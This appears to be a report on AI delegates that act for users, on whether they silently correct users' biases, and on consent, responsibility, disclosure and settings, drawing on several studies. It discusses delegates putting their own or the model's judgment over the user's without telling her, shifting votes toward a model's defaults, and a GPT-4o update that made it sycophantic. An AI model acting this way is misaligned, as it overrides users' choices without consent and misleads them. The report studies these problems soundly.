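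**Refusing a vaccine** is a mistake by every standard if a mother refuses because she wrongly thinks the vaccine is more dangerous than the disease. Her refusal is harder to call a mistake if she knows the risks but dreads causing a death more than failing to prevent one. That dread is part of what she cares about, so Bernheim and colleagues' doubts about proving someone's goals wrong apply to it. All three theories are about what is best for the person choosing, judged by her own values, but here the child bears the risk. A delegate could therefore have good reason to urge vaccination even if the mother has made no mistake in this sense. Most of the models in Zhang and Ma's study accepted the vaccine for almost all of their twins, so delegates built on them might never detect that a mother had an objection to discuss.

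The theories differ most sharply over spending now instead of saving. The person in the earlier example planned to wait an extra day for $110, but wanted the $100 when the time came. Sunstein and Thaler's definition favors waiting if her later choice was a lapse of self-control. Under Bernheim and Rangel's standard, both choices count unless there is evidence that she was confused when she made one of them. If both count, the standard doesn't determine which is better for her. Infante and colleagues would question why her plan should have more authority than her later choice.

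Asking her doesn't resolve this, because her answer may change on the day, just as her choice did. Better evidence would be a step she has already taken to limit her later choices, such as setting up an automatic transfer to savings on payday. That would show which of her two choices she was trying to prevent.

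## Does it matter that nobody decided on the correction?

Users would welcome some of a delegate's corrections. Suppose two companies sell delegates that choose using the right odds even when the user misreads a 50% chance as 30%. The first company designed its delegate to do this and tells its customers so. The second company only instructed its delegate to choose as the user would, but the underlying model happens to predict that people read odds correctly.

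Both delegates buy the same things, so for now the user does equally well with either. Any problem with the second delegate must therefore involve something else, such as what she agreed to or who is responsible for the result.

### Consent and responsibility

The first company's customer agreed to have her misread odds corrected, while the second company's customer agreed only to a delegate that chooses as she does. If asked, the second customer would very likely have agreed to have a misread number corrected, but it is much less certain that she would have agreed to have her attitude to risk corrected. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, even people who had asked to follow the independence rule changed their choices to fit it in only about a third of the cases where the two conflicted.

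The second delegate doesn't distinguish between these cases, because nobody built it specifically to look for misread odds. The same tendency that corrects her misreading may also make it gamble when she, knowing the correct odds, would have taken a sure $40. She would probably agree to the first correction, but that agreement doesn't cover the second.

People hire advisers to save them from mistakes, and they don't approve each correction individually. A woman who hires an accountant would be annoyed if he copied her errors. But she knows that she has hired an accountant and roughly what accountants correct. If she has asked for an AI copy of herself, she has no reason to expect it to correct her mistakes.

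She can also ask the accountant why he moved her savings, and dismiss him if she doesn't like the answer. If a delegate moves them because its model corrects her choices by default, its developer can truthfully say that nobody set it to do so. Several parties may also share the responsibility. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, and sets boundaries. Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A delegate could gamble for a cautious user because of the model, the developer's prompt or the limited information in the user's own record.

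Not having intended the correction is a weak excuse. A carmaker has to fix a car that pulls to the left even if no engineer designed it to. It matters more whether the developer knew about the tendency or could easily have found out. Researchers have published evidence of hyper-rational forecasts since 2024, so a developer who uses such a model without checking is at least responsible for not checking. Once a developer has measured the correction, leaving it in place is a decision the developer can be asked to defend.

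### Corrections that change without notice

Nobody chooses the size of a correction that arises by accident. Twins are less accurate for some groups of people than for others, so two users with the same habit may be treated differently. The amount of correction can also change when a company replaces the model. In Zhang and Ma's study, twins of the same people refused a vaccine about seven times as often with a later version of DeepSeek V3 as with an earlier one. A service that switched between the two would treat reluctant parents differently even if nobody had revised its policy.

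Updates have accidentally changed how models treat users. According to *SpecEval* (2025), an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, which the company's Model Spec prohibited. Users could see the flattery, and the written rule made clear that it was a fault. If an update made a delegate take slightly more risk with its users' money, the change would be harder to notice. Without a standard for how much of a user's caution the delegate should keep, it would also be unclear whether the change was a fault.

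Human advisers vary too, and a cautious one may retire and hand his clients to a bolder one. But the clients usually meet the new adviser and can ask about his approach. A developer who has chosen a level of correction can also test each new model against it.

Another objection is that the user stops seeing her own errors. A woman who picks the wrong phone plan finds out when the bill arrives, and may read the next contract more carefully. If a delegate picks the right plan without telling her it corrected her choice, she saves money but learns nothing. That is often a good trade, just as most people are happy to leave long division to a calculator. It is a worse trade if she needs the same skill to judge whether the delegate is doing its job. Telling her about the correction helps, because she at least knows which of her habits needed correcting.

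Silent corrections could also compound if the delegate treats its own purchases as evidence of the user's tastes. Suppose she departs from a rational benchmark in 30 of 100 choices and the delegate reproduces 40% of those departures, or 12. If it then learns from its own 100 choices and again reproduces 40% of the departures, only about 5 will be left. The real rate might well differ between rounds. A developer could prevent the problem by recording which choices the user made herself and having the delegate learn only from those.

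### Can a developer avoid choosing?

A developer can't avoid these objections by building a delegate with no influence, because the user's record never covers every choice and the delegate has to fill the gaps somehow. It could use the textbook answer, the average person's choice or the user's most recent habit, and each would lead to different purchases. Sunstein and Thaler made a similar argument about cafeterias, where somebody has to decide which food comes first.

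Copying users' errors is also a choice, and sometimes a hard one to defend. Suppose a developer finds that its delegate ignores decoys, such as the $160 printer that nobody has a reason to buy. The developer could retrain the delegate to fall for decoys as often as the user does, but it would then be deliberately letting sellers steer the delegate as well as the user. Many users would probably prefer the accidental correction.

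So we can't object to a delegate merely because it influences its user. But if some default is unavoidable, we have reason to examine it, just as a cafeteria manager who knows that the first dish sells best has reason to think about which dish to put first.

### When a model is told to judge

If a developer does want a delegate to judge what is best for its user, the model's own opinions may influence the result. Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2026) tested this with votes on public policy in *From Delegates to Trustees*. They call a system that mirrors a person a "delegate" and one that judges for her a "trustee", while this report calls both AI delegates. The distinction comes from political theory. In 1774, Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that a representative owed them his judgment and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion.

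GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. Four models then voted on behalf of each one on ten contested policies, such as increasing immigration, and on five where experts largely agree, such as requiring vaccination for schoolchildren. To mirror a voter, the model read the biography and predicted her vote. To judge for her, it rated from 0 to 100 how good each outcome would be for her. In one version it gave separate ratings for the short and the long term, which the researchers combined as

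total = w × short-term rating + (1 − w) × long-term rating,

where w is the weight on the short term. The vote went to the outcome with the higher total. Another version used ratings for six five-year periods and discounted the later ones.

One of the imaginary voters, Maria, is a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. When asked to mirror her, Claude predicted she would vote against universal healthcare. When it judged for her, it rated a "yes" vote 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a "no" vote 75 in the short term and 50 in the long term. The totals are equal when w, the weight on the short-term rating, is 0.5. "No" wins by 65 to 61 when w is 0.6, and "yes" wins by 64 to 60 when w is 0.4, so whoever sets w decides how the system votes for Maria.

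The researchers also asked each model for its own opinion of every policy, without mentioning a voter. They call this the model's default. The table shows how often the votes on contested policies agreed with it:

| | Mirroring the voter | Judging, with most weight on the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
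| Democratic voters, all models | 92% | 86% |
| Independent voters, all models | 78% | 81% |
| Republican voters, all models | 19% | 62% |

Republicans were 36 of the 100 voters, and changes in their votes account for nearly all of the overall increase. The shift was also larger for voters with incomes under $50,000 (from 54% to 76%) than for those with incomes over $100,000 (from 73% to 78%).

On the five policies where experts agree, judging brought the votes closer to the expert view for every model except GPT-4o mini. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off between better-informed decisions on settled questions and more bias on contested ones. But the models' defaults matched the expert view in almost every case, so the votes may have moved closer to the expert view just because they moved toward the default.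 To tell whether this is what happened, researchers would need policies on which a model's default differs from the expert view.

The voters were synthetic, so nobody can check how they would really have voted or whether the judged votes would have served them better. The mirrored votes may also exaggerate the party divide. Real Republicans and Democrats aren't as neatly split as 19% and 92%, and some of the shift could come from relying less on party stereotypes.

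Still, the researchers in this experiment explicitly asked for the judgment, controlled w and could report what happened when w changed. Fulay and colleagues argue that users should be told if an AI system uses its own judgment like this. The developer of a hyper-rational mirror has asked only for a prediction, so there is no w to disclose, and any judgment in the output is presented to the user as a statement about herself. Maria can disagree if she hears that universal healthcare would be good for her, but she has less reason to question a vote that the system presents as her own.

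### Which self does the delegate serve?

A person may also disagree with herself. Schrage's *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?* (2026) starts from a 1978 article by the economist Thomas Schelling, who described self-control as a contest between a person's present and future selves. A dieter, for example, wants to lose weight but at midnight wants ice cream. Schrage argues that an agent acting for such a person always takes a side, "by default or by design". By default, it sides with whichever self wrote the prompt.

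Schrage's main example is a finance chief who tells an agent to flag any supplier contract that renews at an increase of more than 5%. At 11 p.m., she tells it to push one through anyway. An agent that simply obeys sides with her tired self against the self who made the rule. Schrage would have the agent record the conflict and show it to her. He proposes that people write a charter, a set of standing instructions on what an agent should do, what it should question and when it should ask. In his view, the charter has authority because its author wrote it after reflection, away from the temptation, and was willing to have it judged by later results. He doesn't claim that the self who writes it is the real one.

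Schrage supports this with argument and examples, not experiments. The charter also isn't neutral, since it gives a person's planning self more authority than their acting self, which Infante and colleagues question. But his central point also applies in reverse to hyper-rational delegates. He worries that agents will serve the user's impulsive self. A model that expects people to save, calculate and ignore sunk costs is more likely to serve the planning self, and may never order the ice cream. Many people would be grateful for that, but they didn't choose to put their planning self in charge.

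#### Drift in matters of taste

Delegates can also change choices that have no rational benchmark. In *The Basic B\*\*\* Effect*, Matz, Horton and Goethals had GPT-4o choose for 1,000 American Facebook users between pairs of pages that each user already followed, such as those of musicians or newspapers. A generic version received no information about the user, while a personalized version received the user's age and gender, ten other pages the user followed and a summary of the user's posts. The researchers compared the results with picking one page from each pair at random.

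Both versions favored popular pages. The generic version reduced how distinct a person's choices were from other people's by 0.21 standard deviations, and the personalized version, which had more information about the person, reduced it by only 0.08. However, the personalized version reduced the variety of topics within a person's choices more, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with 0.21.

These effects are small, and the random baseline probably exaggerates them, because users picking their favorite from each pair might also have chosen popular pages and a narrower range of topics. Still, the study shows that a personal record doesn't remove a model's own tendencies, even in matters of taste, where nobody can defend the change as correcting a mistake.

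### Four ways to make it a decision

A developer could build a delegate that mirrors its user, corrects her openly, asks her, or discloses its tendencies and lets her adjust them.

Mirroring comes closest to what someone means by "choose as I would", but the user keeps suffering from mistakes she would want fixed. It is also hard to do well, because current twins are poor at predicting which person has which bias.

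Open correction works best for plain errors, such as wrong odds or bad arithmetic. The company can tell users what it corrects, and they can complain if it goes further. Someone still has to choose the benchmark and defend it to users who disagree, as Maria might about w. Limiting the correction to plain errors avoids most of those disputes, but the delegate then has to distinguish a misread number from a dislike of risk, which it often can't do from choices alone.

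#### Asking the user

OpenAI's written position is closest to asking. Its October 2026 Model Spec rests on five values: faithfulness to what people intend, limiting harm, honesty, supporting people's ability to choose for themselves, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where instructions don't cover a situation.

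The document also limits that judgment. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model undermines a person's agency and risks paternalism when it "privately decides" what she really wants. For example, someone who has written an angry email might regret sending it. The model may point this out and help her reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

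This rules out deliberate, hidden correction, but it may not prevent correction by default, in which the model may have no separate view of what she "really" wants and simply predicts her choice wrongly. Newsroom America reports that the new Spec also tells the model to use conversations and memories as evidence of people's preferences. A model could follow that guidance carefully and still infer that the person it serves is more rational than she is. Mowshowitz criticizes many of the new examples for having answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The Spec is also an aim that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully meet, and users and developers can change most of its rules, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

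The delegate may also be unable to tell when it should ask. In an earlier invented example, a user departed from a benchmark in 30 of 100 choices. Her delegate predicted 12 of these departures, missed the other 18, and predicted 7 that she wouldn't have made. If it asks her whenever its prediction differs from the benchmark, it will ask 19 questions. None will be about the 18 choices it is correcting, because in those cases it wrongly predicts that she will follow the benchmark.

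It could catch some of the 18 by also asking about a random sample of choices, or about every choice above a certain price. Either rule takes up time the user hoped to save, and if there are too many questions, she may approve everything without thinking. Schrage suggests withholding the agent's finished work on important matters until the user has made a substantive change to her request, such as changing an assumption or a constraint. That makes automatic approval harder, but it is irritating if the request was right the first time. He concedes that people may not want to be monitored like this, and that agents that simply do things may be "more mercy than menace".

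#### Letting the user set it by domain

People's wishes vary a great deal from one part of life to another. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine domains. Each person rated one task per domain and said how much of it an AI system should do if it could do the whole thing:

| | None of the task | The entire task |
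|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 31.8% | 10.0% |
| All nine domains | 16.0% | 15.0% |

Personal finance had the second-highest share of people who wanted to hand over nothing and the third-highest share who wanted to hand over everything. Any single setting a company chose for all its customers' finances would therefore displease many of them.

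People wanted more automation when they trusted the AI agent more or expected to save money. They wanted somewhat less when they worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling. A delegate could have that effect even if it made no mistakes. Those who wanted at least some automation also described how the AI should do the task. In about 48% of the usable answers, people asked it to carry out the task itself, and in 66% they asked it to help or work alongside them. These figures include the 26% in which they asked for both. One person wanted it to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes".

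Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while a human stays involved or keeps the final say. The evidence that people want the final say is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because only 8.8% of the answers explicitly asked for review, approval or some other form of control, though some people may have taken it for granted. The participants were also unusually comfortable with AI, and 62% reported a positive attitude to it. The survey shows where they would accept a delegate, but it didn't ask whether they would want one that corrects their mistakes.

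Domains may be too broad for that second question. Someone might want her delegate to correct her arithmetic about savings but not her caution, although both belong to personal finance. Separate settings for facts, attitude to risk and self-control would fit the problem better but be harder to explain.

Disclosure and settings fit the hope in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) for AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". But a company can't disclose a tendency it hasn't measured, and to measure it, the company has to ask users to make some choices themselves before they see the delegate's. Users may also choose the wrong settings. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, people were barely better than chance at picking the delegate that matched them. Many others will never open the settings, so the company still has to choose their defaults.
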